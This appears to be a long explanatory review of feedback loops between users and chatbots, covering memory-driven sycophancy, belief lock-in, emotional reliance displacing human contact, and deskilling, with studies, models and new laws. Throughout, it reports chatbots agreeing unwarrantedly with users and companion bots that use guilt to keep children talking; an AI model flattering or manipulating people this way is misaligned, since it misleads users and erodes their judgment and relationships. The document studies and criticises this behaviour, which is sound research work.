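After talking with the woman whose team went to lunch without her, the software might store a note that her colleagues exclude her. Three weeks later, she asks in a new chat for help answering a colleague's short email. Because of the note, the chatbot may interpret the email as another slight, and the software may store that interpretation too. Memory carries the chatbot's earlier position into later conversations, so a loop can escalate more easily.

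Jain, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, measured part of this effect. They had 38 American students use a chatbot for two weeks, sending an average of 90 queries each. The researchers then gave five models ten accounts of quarrels in which the person asking had been in the wrong. Each model answered with no background, with a student's past conversations, or with a short memory profile drawn from those conversations. A reply counted as sycophantic if it didn't suggest that the person had done anything wrong.

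| Model | Sycophantic replies without background | Change with past conversations (points) | Change with memory profile (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +12 | +45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +2 | +33 |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 73% | +4 | +16 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +25 | no significant change |
| GPT-5.1 | 41% | no significant change | no significant change |

For three of the models, a summary of the user had a much larger effect on sycophancy than the conversations it came from. But the researchers paired the summary with an instruction to personalise the reply, and that instruction may explain much of the difference. The length of the conversation history can also matter, since unrelated conversations with no information about the user raised sycophancy by 15 points in Llama 4 Scout and 9 in Gemini 2.5 Pro.

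Jain and colleagues also asked students how closely political explanations from two of the models matched their own views. Past conversations brought the explanations closer to a student's views only if the model could infer the student's politics from those conversations.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested 14 models with invented users. Placing a one-paragraph profile of the user just before a question raised inappropriate agreement by 7.0 points on average. The increase ranged from 0.3 points for Claude Opus 4.6 to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. A profile of someone else made little difference, so the models were responding to how well the profile matched the question. Putting a long technical conversation between the profile and the question reduced the combined effect to 2.4 points.

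Even without a profile, models agreed inappropriately 34.2% of the time with users who seemed closed to disagreement, compared with 14.0% for those who seemed most open to it. The users who seemed closed to disagreement are also the least likely to look for a second opinion.

Both experiments measured only how the chatbot responds to information about a user. They did not follow users through successive conversations to see whether the chatbot's agreement changed their beliefs and whether those changed beliefs were then stored in its memory. OpenAI reported in its account of the GPT-4o update that memory had made sycophancy worse in some cases, but it had no evidence that memory did so broadly.

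### When millions of users share one model

A chatbot's memory may trap one person in a feedback loop, but training extends the loop to everyone who uses the same model. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) proposes that this wider loop could entrench false beliefs across a population.

Suppose a hundred people want to know how many days cooked rice keeps in the fridge. They learn a little from their own kitchens, and they also ask a chatbot that has learned from what all of them believe. Each person treats the chatbot's answer as independent evidence, although the answer partly repeats their own opinion. They become more confident, the chatbot learns from that confidence, and everyone counts the same evidence again.

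In Qiu and colleagues' mathematical model, the outcome depends on three quantities. One is the number of users, N − 1, where N also counts the chatbot. The others are λ₁, the weight the chatbot gives each user's belief, and λ₂, the weight each user gives the chatbot's. A weight of 1 means treating the other's belief as being as reliable as one's own. Beliefs lock in when

(N − 1) · λ₁ · λ₂ > 1

With a hundred users, weights just above 0.1 are enough to cross the threshold. Above it, the confidence people gain from repetition grows exponentially while the evidence from their own kitchens accumulates at a steady rate, so new evidence matters less and less. At or below the threshold, everyone eventually reaches the truth.

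The condition is harder to meet than it looks. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that people tend to give each opinion less weight as a group grows. If the chatbot averaged its hundred users' beliefs, giving each a weight of 0.01, beliefs would lock in only if users trusted the chatbot more than themselves. The theorem shows only that the group will never settle exactly on the truth, so the group's final error could be small. The model also leaves out fact-checking and whatever a chatbot can learn without relying on human opinion.

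Qiu and colleagues also simulated 100 people with a small language model and had them repeatedly consult an "authority" that summarised the group's views. Opinions on all four topics converged near one extreme. Because the simulated people had instructions about how far to trust the authority, the result shows how lock-in could happen but is little evidence of how likely it is.

### A test on real messages

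For evidence from real users, the team used WildChat, a collection of 837,989 conversations from a site that gave 167,062 people access to GPT models over about a year. They extracted millions of concepts from the conversations and arranged them in a tree, with related concepts on neighbouring branches. They measured diversity mainly by how far apart two randomly chosen concepts from users' messages lay in the tree, and focused on concepts related to morality, politics or religion.

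The diversity of these concepts fell over the year among GPT-4 users, as the hypothesis predicts, but rose among GPT-3.5 users. Qiu and colleagues suggest that people may have been learning to use chatbots for a wider range of things. People may also have used the two models for different kinds of work, though the researchers doubt that this explains the large difference on moral and political subjects.

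The researchers then looked for sudden changes in the trend when the site switched to a newer version of a model. Other influences usually change gradually, so a sharp bend on that date would suggest that the new version caused it. The trend in their main measure turned downwards at all three switches they could test, though the other measures did not all support one of these results. Among the most active 1% of users, new model versions were linked to lower diversity in all six variants of the analysis, but only two of the results were statistically significant.

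This is weak evidence for the loop. A new version might change which tasks people bring to the site, and the analysis measured the subjects people wrote about, which can narrow without anyone changing their mind. The researchers call the evidence early and say they aren't certain why diversity fell.

### Weakening the loop

Developers can intervene at several points between a user approving a response and the training of the next model. Bhattacharjee and colleagues recommend collecting ratings from a more representative group of people and checking how often raters reward agreement with false claims. Developers could then give the responses rewarded for such agreement less weight before training.

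Another approach is to correct the reward. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* proposes a penalty just large enough to stop training from increasing sycophancy. In the earlier example, deducting 0.2 from the score of every agreeable reply would keep the agreement rate at 30%. A real system would also need to distinguish unwarranted agreement from justified agreement.

After the GPT-4o episode, OpenAI said it would give more weight to long-term satisfaction, add sycophancy tests to its release process and treat problems with a model's behaviour as grounds for blocking a launch. Collecting ratings later could help in some cases, since people in Anthropic's data often judged a conversation differently once they regretted acting on it. Later ratings would be less useful for detecting conversations that led to false beliefs, because users continued to rate those favourably.

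Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest leaving the user's stored profile out when a question calls for factual correction. In *FIGS*, a system prompt telling models to prioritise accuracy reduced sycophancy in all eight models tested, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, but seven of them became needlessly cold significantly more often.

### Has sycophancy fallen?

Sycophancy has almost disappeared on older tests. *Narration-of-Thought* (2026) reports rates at or near zero for four models across 720 replies, and interprets this as a sign that the tests have become too easy. Anthropic also reports that sycophancy has declined across generations of its models.

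Other results show less progress. *The Granularity Gap* (2026) compared three generations of Google's Gemini models and found that the average sycophancy score rose from 1.43 in Gemini 2.0 to 1.83 in Gemini 2.5, then returned to 1.48 in Gemini 3.0. The difference between Gemini 2.0 and Gemini 3.0 was not statistically significant.

The broadest comparison, *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026), covers 102 models from 17 companies, including leading models as of September 2026. Every model gave more considerations for the user's position than against it, and sycophancy showed no significant trend by release date. But this measure also counts support for users who are right. Bhattacharjee and colleagues counted only unwarranted agreement and found rates from 0.2% to 47.9% when their 14 models had no information about the user.

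## How emotional reliance can displace other people

Suppose a man moves to a new city for work and knows nobody there. One evening he asks a chatbot to help him word a message to his manager, mentions that he has had a miserable week, and gets a kind reply. The next time he feels low, he opens the chatbot instead of phoning his brother, who might be busy or tell him to cheer up. His brother hears from him less and starts phoning less too. A year later, the man has fewer people to phone on a bad evening, which gives him more reason to open the chatbot.

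Unlike the loops in earlier sections, this one passes through the user's friends and relatives, and it could continue even if the chatbot's replies never changed. In *Stumbling Into AI Emotional Dependence*, Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026) describe it as path dependence, in which one choice makes the same choice more likely next time. They argue that people seldom set out to find comfort from AI and usually come across it while doing something practical, as the man did.

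There are two alternatives to the view that chatbots displace other people. One is that lonely people simply use chatbots more and would be just as lonely without them. The other is that chatbots supplement human company, by offering comfort at three in the morning or letting a shy person rehearse a difficult conversation. According to the Stanford Social Innovation Review, De Freitas and colleagues found that AI companions could reduce loneliness about as much as contact with a person does.

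The accounts differ on what should happen when someone stops using AI. If chatbots displace other people, the user should spend more time with others and feel less lonely. If chatbots supplement human contact, loneliness should rise. If heavy use is only a symptom, little should change. Each account could be right about some users.

### Adding a chatbot for a month

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu et al., 2025) describes a four-week trial by the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI in which 981 people talked to GPT-4o for at least five minutes a day. The researchers randomly assigned participants to text, a neutral voice or a more expressive voice, and to personal topics, non-personal topics or a free choice. None of these conditions had a significant effect on loneliness, socialising, problematic use or emotional dependence (measured by questions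 about distress at separation and feelings of needing the chatbot).

People who chose to use the chatbot for longer had worse results on all four measures. Displacement could explain this, but people may also have used the chatbot more because they were having a bad month. Use was also light, averaging 5.3 minutes a day in an earlier version of Fang and colleagues' paper, and even the heaviest user averaged under 28 minutes. Loneliness and socialising both fell slightly across the whole sample, but there was no group without a chatbot for comparison, so the season or the holidays might account for the change.

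The same trial did find a change in whom people wanted to talk to. Shi and colleagues report that, among participants assigned personal topics, the preference for discussing personal issues with a human fell by 10.3% and the preference for AI rose by 11.6%. The changes were 5.4% and 9.5% among participants who chose their own topics, and negligible among those assigned non-personal topics. Because the researchers assigned topics at random, this is better evidence of cause than the link with minutes of use. The shift may be an early step towards displacement, but people were only stating a preference, and those with personal topics did not socialise significantly less than the others.

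An average can also hide what happens to the heaviest users. For the companion study, *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025), Phang, Lampe and colleagues ran automated classifiers over more than 3 million conversations and analysed 4,076 survey responses. A small number of users produced a disproportionate share of the emotional content, and very heavy users reported more signs of dependence. Even among heavy users of voice mode, only a minority thought of ChatGPT as a friend. Survey respondents had chosen to answer a pop-up, so the survey results may not hold for users in general.

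### Liking it less and wanting it more

In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) tested whether a chatbot that behaves like a friend makes people want more of its company. They adjusted the internal activity of a Llama model to produce five versions, ranging from cold and formal to one that joked, claimed to have feelings and took an interest in the user. They had 2,028 British adults each talk to one version for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks.

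In the first conversation, people rated the friendlier versions of the AI 11 points more engaging than the colder ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth, the difference had fallen to 4 points. Yet across the month, users of the friendlier versions were about 6 points sadder when conversations ended, and by the end they were about 6 points more interested in seeking AI companionship in future. Attachment was highest with the moderately friendly version rather than the friendliest.

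Addiction researchers distinguish liking something from wanting it, because people can go on wanting what they no longer enjoy. Kirk and colleagues classified 23.0% of participants as wanting the chatbot more while liking it less. They estimated that for every 23 people who used a friendlier version instead of a colder one, one more developed this pattern. When people also discussed emotional topics instead of politics, the figure was one in 11.

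These figures may overstate dependence. Much of the increase in sadness came in the last week, when participants were about to lose access, and feeling sad when a month-long routine ends does not mean a person couldn't stop. In the largest group, at 45.2%, liking the chatbot and wanting it increased together.

The friendlier versions had no detectable effect on social health, a score that combined loneliness with contact with friends and family. Their users did better by 0.04 standard deviations (a measure of how much people typically differ from the average), with a range of uncertainty from −0.02 to 0.10. So attachment to a chatbot can grow for a month without measurable harm to someone's social life. However, the study compared kinds of chatbot with each other, so any displacement that friendly and cold versions cause equally would not show up.

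A 21-day trial by Guingrich and Graziano assigned 183 people to either talk to an AI companion or play word games every day. It found no overall difference between the groups in loneliness or relationships, according to a summary in *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026). Four weeks after the trial, the word games had proved more habit-forming than the companion.

### A chatbot, a stranger or a journal

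Three weeks without harm is some reassurance, but the man in the new city might have spent those weeks getting to know a colleague. The University of British Columbia's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026) describes a trial in which 296 first-semester students spent two weeks texting a randomly chosen fellow student, chatting with a supportive chatbot called Sam, or writing one sentence a day in a journal.

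404 Media's *Texting a Random Stranger Better for Loneliness Than Talking to a Chatbot* reports that loneliness fell by about 9% among students who texted another student. Talking to Sam, a chatbot, was no better for loneliness than writing in a journal. Students were in a less negative mood after talking to Sam, so it did comfort them, but it didn't make them feel less alone.

Sam also expressed more empathy than the human partners, but students expressed much less empathy towards Sam than towards each other. The lead author, Ruo-Ning Li, suspects the chatbot helped less because it didn't give students the chance to support somebody else. There are simpler explanations too. In *Texting a stranger works better to fight loneliness*, Petrova (2026) notes that the human pairs met briefly in the laboratory before texting, and that a fellow student can invite you to a study group.

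The result is evidence against the idea that a chatbot can replace a person, at least for these students, most of whom weren't very lonely at the start. The students who talked to Sam did not become lonelier, so the result doesn't show displacement. The senior author, Elizabeth Dunn, thinks AI companions could still help people with fewer chances to meet others, such as some elderly adults.

### When friends seem like harder work

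Relying on a chatbot might change how people feel about their friends before it makes them see less of them. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) had 592 people discuss a personal problem with either a sycophantic or a neutral chatbot. Afterwards, those who had used the sycophantic one expected to need slightly more effort to make a friend, partner or relative understand them. They also felt more strongly that they had already talked about the problem enough.

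The team then ran a three-week trial with 1,364 people, most of whom had 12 conversations with a sycophantic, neutral or challenging chatbot. People who talked to the sycophantic chatbot rated their satisfaction with real-world social contact at 5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70 among those who talked to the neutral one. They spent as much time with other people as before and felt no less understood by them. But they now felt almost as well understood by the chatbot as by other people, and the narrowing of this gap statistically accounted for 41% of the difference in satisfaction.

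A difference of 0.19 points is small, and satisfaction was an exploratory measure. The topics also involved actions that might be unwise, such as ending a friendship, where sycophancy was likely to matter most. Still, the experiment suggests how the man's calls to his brother might start to feel like an effort. Cheng and colleagues found that sycophancy can also make people less willing to repair a quarrel. That would leave them with fewer people to turn to.

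### Which comes first, loneliness or the chatbot?

No trial has lasted long enough for researchers to observe a person's circle of friends shrinking. Surveys can cover longer periods, but it is harder to establish cause from them.

A study published in *Nature Human Behaviour* in August 2026 surveyed 1,131 users of Character.AI, 244 of whom also donated their chats. Stanford HAI's *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds* (2026) reports that fewer than 12% gave companionship as their main reason for using it. But just over half described their chatbots with words such as "friend" or "romantic partner", and users sought emotional or social support in more than 80% of the donated sessions. Asking people why they use a chatbot may therefore miss much of their emotional reliance.

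Users who were more willing to disclose sensitive matters to a chatbot tended to have lower well-being, although confiding in other people is usually linked to higher well-being. Intense use was also linked to lower well-being among people who had few friends and relatives to talk to. The researchers suggest that chatbot companions act as a "social snack", easing loneliness briefly without meeting the need behind it. However, people have more to disclose when life is going badly, and a one-time survey can't show whether the confiding or the unhappiness came first.

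In *Living with AI Companions*, some of the same researchers (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) followed Character.AI users for about a year, surveying 1,182 people and hearing back from 439. People who used chatbots intensively at the start used them more for companionship later, and people who sought companionship at the start went on to use them more intensively. This suggests that the habit reinforces itself.

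The evidence that the habit also displaced other people is weaker. Heavier users at the second survey tended to spend less time with others in person, and people who spent less time with others tended to have lower well-being. Both associations were weak, at −0.17 and about 0.14 on standardised scales. Their product implies that one standard deviation more use is associated with only about 0.02 standard deviations lower well-being through reduced contact. The researchers measured time with other people only at the second survey, so participants could have lost friends before their use increased. Nearly two-thirds of the original participants didn't return, and their experiences may have been different.

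In *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, Folk and Dunn (2026) tested whether changes in people's use of AI for companionship predicted later changes in loneliness, and the reverse, as in the Granger tests described earlier. They surveyed more than 2,000 adults in the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia four times over a year, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Chatbots Are Like Potato Chips*.

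Folk and Dunn's results depended on how they measured loneliness. When they used a single question about emotional isolation, increases in social chatbot use predicted increases in loneliness. When they used a broader and more stable measure of social connection, people who felt less connected later used chatbots more, but chatbot use did not significantly predict a loss of connection. The broader measure therefore supports only one direction of the feedback loop. Perhaps chatbot use affects a passing feeling of isolation more than it affects friendships. Folk and Dunn call their analysis exploratory and urge caution about the results.

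### Two weeks without AI

The experiment by Zhao and colleagues is the most direct test of displacement because it took AI away from people who already relied on it. Between May and July 2026, they assigned 306 ChatGPT users to go without AI assistants for 14 days and 319 to do so for one day. The one-day group served as the control. Giving both groups a similar task made people less likely to drop out or guess what the researchers hoped to find.

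A browser extension blocked 36 AI services. It also checked each person's recent ChatGPT conversations, including those on their phone, for messages sent during the ban. Participants answered surveys before, during and after the two weeks. On other days, they reported how many people they had interacted with and for how long. The table shows how the 14-day group differed from the one-day group, after adjusting for their starting levels.

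| Outcome | Difference (standard deviations) | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|
| Loneliness | −0.10 | Yes |
| Frequency of in-person contact | +0.18 | Yes |
| Feeling of social support | +0.10 | Yes |
| Satisfaction with social contact | +0.14 | No |
| Daily number of social interactions | +0.15 | Yes |
| Daily time spent socialising | +0.13 | No, though the gap grew significantly over the two weeks |
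| Daily time spent working | −0.05 | No |
| Loneliness two weeks after AI use resumed | −0.16 | Yes |

The results are what displacement predicts and the opposite of what the supplement account predicts, at least for the average participant. They also don't fit the idea that AI use is only a symptom of loneliness.

Productivity was the most frequent purpose of AI use for 84.4% of participants, and a fifth had never used it socially. AI may therefore displace other people even without an emotional bond. During the ban, people asked relatives for recipes and brainstormed with colleagues. Asking for a recipe isn't very personal, but it is a reason to call your mother, and the conversation may well move on to other things.

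This could also explain why the trials that added a chatbot found so little. Five minutes of assigned conversation a day doesn't stop anyone from asking a colleague for help, but someone who has taken every small question to ChatGPT for two years may already have stopped asking. Consistent with this, loneliness fell more among people who had held their accounts for longer. But it fell no more among those who used AI for more minutes a day, which fits poorly with the simple explanation that time with the chatbot replaces time with people.

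Loneliness fell by an average of 0.10 standard deviations, a small effect that would move a person from the 50th percentile of loneliness to about the 46th. The true effect could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.01 to 0.19 standard deviations. When the 14-day group described their social lives in their own words, 41.5% of responses mentioned an improvement, 42.3% little or no change, and 8.8% a mixed or worse experience. Neither emotional state nor broader psychological well-being improved significantly.

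Participants reported their own loneliness and social contact, and they knew whether they had given up AI for one day or 14. Those who completed the 14 days also received an $80 bonus, compared with $5.71 for the one-day group. The money or expecting a benefit could have made their answers more positive, although their reported emotional state would then probably have improved too. About 14% of the 14-day group and 26% of the one-day group dropped out, but adjusting for this gave similar results. Of those who finished in the 14-day group, 81% gave up AI completely, so the effect of complete abstinence may be somewhat larger than the table shows.

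The larger figure at follow-up doesn't show that the benefit grew, because only 442 people answered that survey. It is also unclear why the benefit lasted. The 14-day group said they were still using AI less, but the difference between the groups was not significant among the 326 people who shared their ChatGPT records. People in the 14-day group may have kept up the contacts they had made.

Part of the benefit may come from spending less time on devices rather than from giving up AI in particular. In 9.2% of responses, people credited having more free time or fewer distractions as a result. In earlier experiments, giving up social media also increased offline socialising. A comparison group that gave up a different app for two weeks would help separate the two explanations.

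### Break reminders and companion laws

Lawmakers have mostly tried to interrupt the loop by regulating how chatbots treat children. According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee, *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) requires companion chatbots to display a notice at least every three hours of continuing use if the company knows the user is a minor. The notice must remind the user to take a break and that the chatbot isn't human.

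None of the trials described here tested such reminders. A three-hour limit would apply to very long sessions, which may be where the worst harm occurs, but it would rarely have affected the participants in Fang and colleagues' trial. It wouldn't affect a teenager who consults a chatbot for ten minutes whenever something goes wrong.

New York has gone further with a new law, which the governor signed on 28 October 2026, that bans a dozen kinds of "unsafe AI companion features" for under-18s from 1 January 2027, according to Levy (2026) in *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids*. The state's existing companion law requires companies to tell users that they are talking to AI and to respond to signs of suicidal thinking, but Tobey, Carr and Atleson (2026) found in *What 12 State 'Companion Bot' Laws Demand of AI Providers* that it added no special duties for minors.

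*New York Told Chatbots to Stop Pretending to Care* (Brinsa, 2026) lists simulated emotions, flattery and the use of things a child confided earlier among the banned features. The sponsor's memo describes chatbots that act sad when a young user leaves, so that guilt keeps the child talking. The ban also protects users whose age the company hasn't checked, and its wording, as quoted in *New York Bans Unsafe AI Chatbot Features for Minors* (Bot Mutiny, 2026), covers more than products sold as companions. Shi and colleagues had called for that wider scope because people get so much emotional support from general assistants.

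Kirk and colleagues' trial offers indirect evidence about such a ban, though only from adults. Colder chatbots left people less attached to them and less interested in future AI companionship, but no better off socially. Shi and colleagues want to cap what chatbots remember between emotional conversations, but this may achieve less, since giving the model access to earlier chats had little effect on most outcomes in Kirk and colleagues' trial.

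Letting users choose between chatbots probably won't help much. When Ibrahim and colleagues had 500 people try three unlabeled chatbots, one sycophantic, one neutral and one challenging, 54.6% preferred to continue with the sycophantic one, often because it was the easiest to talk to.

These rules also do little about the practical questions that people no longer ask each other. Zhao and colleagues recommend designing assistants to support contact between people, and Shi and colleagues suggest regularly prompting users to take a worry to a friend, relative or professional. A chatbot that helped the man word his message could also suggest that he ask a colleague to read it. Neither team has tested these ideas. In the student trial, simply pairing people up had some lasting effect, since a third of those who texted another student exchanged contact details to stay in touch.

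## How reliance and skill affect each other over repeated use

Suppose a trainee translator starts giving some of her texts to a chatbot. She gets less practice, so her own translations stop improving or get worse. After a few months, the chatbot's drafts look better compared with hers than they used to, so she gives it more of the work. Her skill and her delegation level (the share of her tasks that she hands to AI) now affect each other, which makes this a feedback loop even if the chatbot never changes.

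If an employer told a worker to use AI for exactly a third of her texts, her skill might still fall, but that decline would not change how much she used AI.

### An accounting firm that forgot how to do a task

Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues found a workplace example by accident while interviewing staff at a Finnish firm about automation. They described it in *Consequences of Discontinuing Knowledge Work Automation* (2018) and, after more interviews, in *The Vicious Circles of Skill Erosion* (2023). The software was a specialised program, not a chatbot, and it handled fixed-asset accounting, which means tracking how buildings, machinery and other long-lived property lose value.

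Accounting for depreciation is notoriously difficult in Finland because a company can record one amount in its accounts and another for tax, and the differences build up over the years. Accountants entered each asset's cost and depreciation method into a program, which did the calculations and produced a report laid out like the official tax form. The program also supplied answers to questions the tax office might ask, and one accountant recalled simply pasting them into her replies.

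The program rarely failed, and its supplier updated it whenever the law changed. It could also display explanations of its calculations, but the accountants seldom looked at them. The firm made one employee responsible for keeping up with the rules and teaching the others. One colleague remembered not paying attention during the training because the program already handled the changes.

In 2015, after seven years, the firm replaced the program with a general accounting system that didn't automate this work. The employee who knew the rules left soon afterwards. Some months later, clients and the tax office began asking about figures that didn't match. The accountants hadn't realised that the old program allocated the differences between the two kinds of depreciation, so nobody had been doing it since the change, and they hadn't known to ask for the feature in the new system.

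The firm had to pay the old program's supplier to trace the errors. Meanwhile, the accountants studied tax law and the program's manual, and used Excel and old customer records to work out how the program had reached its results. They solved difficult cases together and wrote their own instructions. Managers sent them on outside courses, which were now compulsory. By mid-2017, the accountants' skills were clearly improving.

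One accountant had never done the work by hand before the program arrived, so she had never developed the skill, and her case was not deskilling.

### How reliance led to complacency

Rinta-Kahila and colleagues drew the process as a causal diagram that begins with a burdensome task. People can lighten the burden by doing the work attentively until they are good at it, or by relying on automation, which helps immediately. But reliance makes them complacent, so they pay less attention to the task and their skill falls. Doing the task themselves then becomes even more burdensome, which makes automation more attractive.

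A second circle in the diagram involves the organisation. The program saved time and caused no visible problems, so managers saw little reason to enforce training or test anyone's knowledge. Staff then paid even less attention to what the program was doing.

The evidence for the diagram comes from interviews with 16 people, only four of whom had lost skill themselves. They were recalling events over several years, and nobody had tested their skills before or after. Still, the unallocated depreciation is hard to attribute to faulty memory.

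The case is stronger evidence that delegation reduces skill than that reduced skill increases delegation. The firm automated most of the task at once, so delegation could not rise much as skill fell. The accountants did plead for automation in the new system, as we would expect from the loop, but people who still had the skill might also have wanted to avoid such tedious work.

A chatbot's mistakes may lessen the problem by keeping some users alert, whereas this program was so reliable that the accountants had no reason to check it. But a chatbot could also make the problem worse, because it can take over part of almost any office task, while the program did only one job.

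### Two equations for skill and delegation

Huang and Vishnoi (2026), in *Path Dependence under Adaptive AI Delegation*, turned this kind of loop into a mathematical model. It describes someone who does many similar tasks and gets feedback on the results, as the translator might from an editor. The model uses five quantities:

- θ, the user's skill, from 0 to 1, where 1 is the best possible unaided performance
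- p, the delegation level, from 0 to 1
- θₐ, the AI's skill, on the same scale as the user's
- Δ, the strength of skill decay when the user delegates
- κ, the speed at which the user adjusts the delegation level

In their simplified form, the equations are:

rate of change of θ = θ(1 − θ) · [(1 − p)(1 − θ) − Δpθ]

rate of change of p = κp(1 − p) · [(1 − θ)² − (1 − θₐ)²]

In the first equation, the term (1 − p)(1 − θ) represents learning, which is faster if the translator does more of the work herself and has more left to learn. The term Δpθ represents forgetting, which is faster if she delegates more and has more skill to lose.

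In the second equation, she delegates more when her average error, (1 − θ)², is larger than the AI's, (1 − θₐ)², and less when it is smaller. The factors θ(1 − θ) and p(1 − p) keep θ and p between 0 and 1 and slow their change near either end.

### One outcome or two

If the delegation level is fixed, only the first equation matters. Skill settles where learning and forgetting cancel out, which is at

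θ = (1 − p) / (1 − p + Δp)

With Δ = 2 and a delegation level of 0.3, the translator's skill settles at 0.7/1.3, or about 0.54, whether she starts as a near-beginner or an expert. At a delegation level of 0.36, it would settle at 0.47.

If the user can adjust her delegation level and the AI's skill is 0.5, the two equations balance when her skill is also 0.5 and her delegation level is 1/3. She then practises just enough to maintain her skill. But this balance is unstable, so a small change can push her away from it.

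If a user starts with a skill of 0.5 and delegates 36% of her work, the learning term is 0.64 × 0.5, or 0.32, and the forgetting term is 2 × 0.36 × 0.5, or 0.36. Because the forgetting term is larger, her skill falls below the AI's. This gives her a reason to delegate more, which makes her skill fall faster, until she delegates everything and has no skill left.

If she starts at 30%, learning (0.35) exceeds forgetting (0.30), and her skill rises above the AI's. She then delegates less and improves further, until she does everything herself at a skill of 1. With fixed delegation, the same two starting points led to skills of 0.47 and 0.54.

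Huang and Vishnoi prove that a single boundary separates the starting points that lead to high skill from those that lead to low skill. Users who start with more skill can initially delegate more work without ending up with low skill, so beginners are more at risk. With κ = 3, the limit for a user who starts with a skill of 0.4 is about 24% of the work.

These extreme outcomes follow partly from the second equation's assumption that people delegate more for as long as the AI has any advantage. Real people also keep tasks because they enjoy them, or because a client insists. If such reasons kept the translator from ever delegating more than a third of her work, her skill could not settle below 0.5.

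### Better AI and hidden losses

Better AI moves the boundary down, so more people end up with low skill. If the AI's skill rises from 0.5 to 0.8, the balance point moves to a skill of 0.8 and a delegation level of 0.11. The translator who was safe with a skill of 0.5 and 30% delegation is now on the side of the boundary that leads to low skill, although she has done nothing differently.

Suppose a user starts with a skill of 0.4 and gives 30% of her work to an AI with a skill of 0.5. Her average error drops at once from 0.36 to about 0.33. Without AI, she would have made larger errors at first but kept improving. Huang and Vishnoi show that the early advantage ends no later than when her skill without AI would have matched the AI's.

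The table gives values calculated from the equations with Δ = 2. Time is in the model's units, which don't correspond to weeks or years.

| AI skill | Balance point: delegation level | Latest end of the early advantage, from a starting skill of 0.4 | Average error if the AI does everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.33 | 0.7 | 0.25 |
| 0.8 | 0.11 | 5.1 | 0.04 |
| 0.9 | 0.05 | 10.9 | 0.01 |

With very good AI, the advantage can last about 15 times as long, which gives the translator much less warning. But the last column shows that if the AI's skill is 0.9, she ends up with an error of 0.01 instead of the zero she would have reached by practising. Few clients would notice the difference, but she would have lost her skill, and her error without AI would be 1, the maximum.

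The long-run loss in results also depends on assuming that anyone who keeps practising eventually becomes perfect and overtakes the AI. If the AI is better than a person could ever become, delegating everything gives better results for as long as the AI is available.

### Models with slow recovery

Other researchers have built similar models that differ mainly in what happens when people try to recover lost skill. *Competitive and Complementary Tools* (Krakauer, 2026) models the effect of a tool's availability, from 0 (never) to 1 (always). Well-trained users keep their skill until availability passes about 0.87, while people who never learned the skill become dependent above about 0.38. Once people are dependent, they recover only if availability falls below 0.38, so cutting it from 0.95 to 0.6 would not help them recover.

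Krakauer also argues that it matters whether users can work out how a tool reaches its results. People can learn something about the layout of a town from a map, while satellite navigation just gives them instructions. In the model, even experts eventually lose their skill if the tool is opaque enough. This may be too pessimistic, because the model assumes that the tool's opacity limits what people can learn even when they do the work themselves, whereas a driver who switches off satellite navigation can still learn from the streets.

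Park, Kim and Han (2026) assume in *The enrichment paradox* that people need some skill to gain more. In their equations, someone who has lost a skill entirely relearns it about 25 times more slowly at first than someone who still has half of it. They conclude that a society that delegated a skill for a decade would need centuries of practice to get it back.

The accounting firm's staff recovered far faster, making clear progress within about two years of losing the program, although they could draw on consultants, written rules and a director who still knew the work. This fits Krakauer's model reasonably well, because the firm had removed nearly all the automation for this task. It is harder to reconcile with near-permanent loss of skill, but the accountants hadn't lost all of theirs.

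Park and colleagues also simulated groups of people and found a sharp threshold. Average skill settled at 0.59 when the AI's capability was 0.85 of an expert's, but at 0.16 when it was 0.90. They estimated capability by dividing AI scores on four professional tests by human experts' scores. This gave 0.86 for GPT-4 in March 2023 and 0.96 for GPT-4.1 in April 2025. These figures probably overstate how much of a job AI can do, since doing well on a bar exam, for example, is only part of being a lawyer.

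### A model in which AI can raise ability

*A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (Jolakoski, Trajanov and colleagues, 2026) allows for both improvement and decline in two broad abilities: fluid intelligence, which people use to reason about unfamiliar problems, and crystallised intelligence, the knowledge they have built up. In the model, each ability supports the growth of the other. AI can strengthen or weaken that support and change how well each ability maintains itself.

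In the model by Jolakoski and colleagues, both abilities settled at a higher level when AI strengthened any one of these four influences, and at a lower level when AI weakened one. But the researchers chose the direction of each effect. The model shows what would follow if AI helped people apply their knowledge to new problems, for example, but it isn't evidence that AI does.

### What researchers have measured

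Researchers have measured some parts of these models separately. Krakauer cites strong evidence that unused skills decay, with cognitive skills fading about twice as fast as physical ones, and that people who hand over one task become more likely to hand over the next. The evidence for two stable outcomes is weaker and indirect. It includes reports that pilots who rarely fly by hand lose confidence and so prefer the autopilot.

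Nobody has yet estimated Huang and Vishnoi's parameters from real users. They explain how to do it, but their worked example uses invented data, in which a user's delegation level rises from 0.20 to 0.38 as skill falls from 0.70 to 0.60. Real users also choose which tasks to do themselves. A translator who keeps only the easy texts will look more skilled than she is, so researchers would need to give her randomly chosen texts to translate without AI.

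Park and colleagues fit part of their model to real data, using maths scores from 15 countries between 2003 and 2022. With only three adjustable numbers, the model matched the scores closely. They used internet adoption to stand in for delegation and took it directly from national figures, so the fit didn't test whether falling skill leads people to delegate more. Countries also changed in many other ways over those two decades. Park and colleagues accept that current evidence supports their decay rates but not the threshold or the two separate outcomes.

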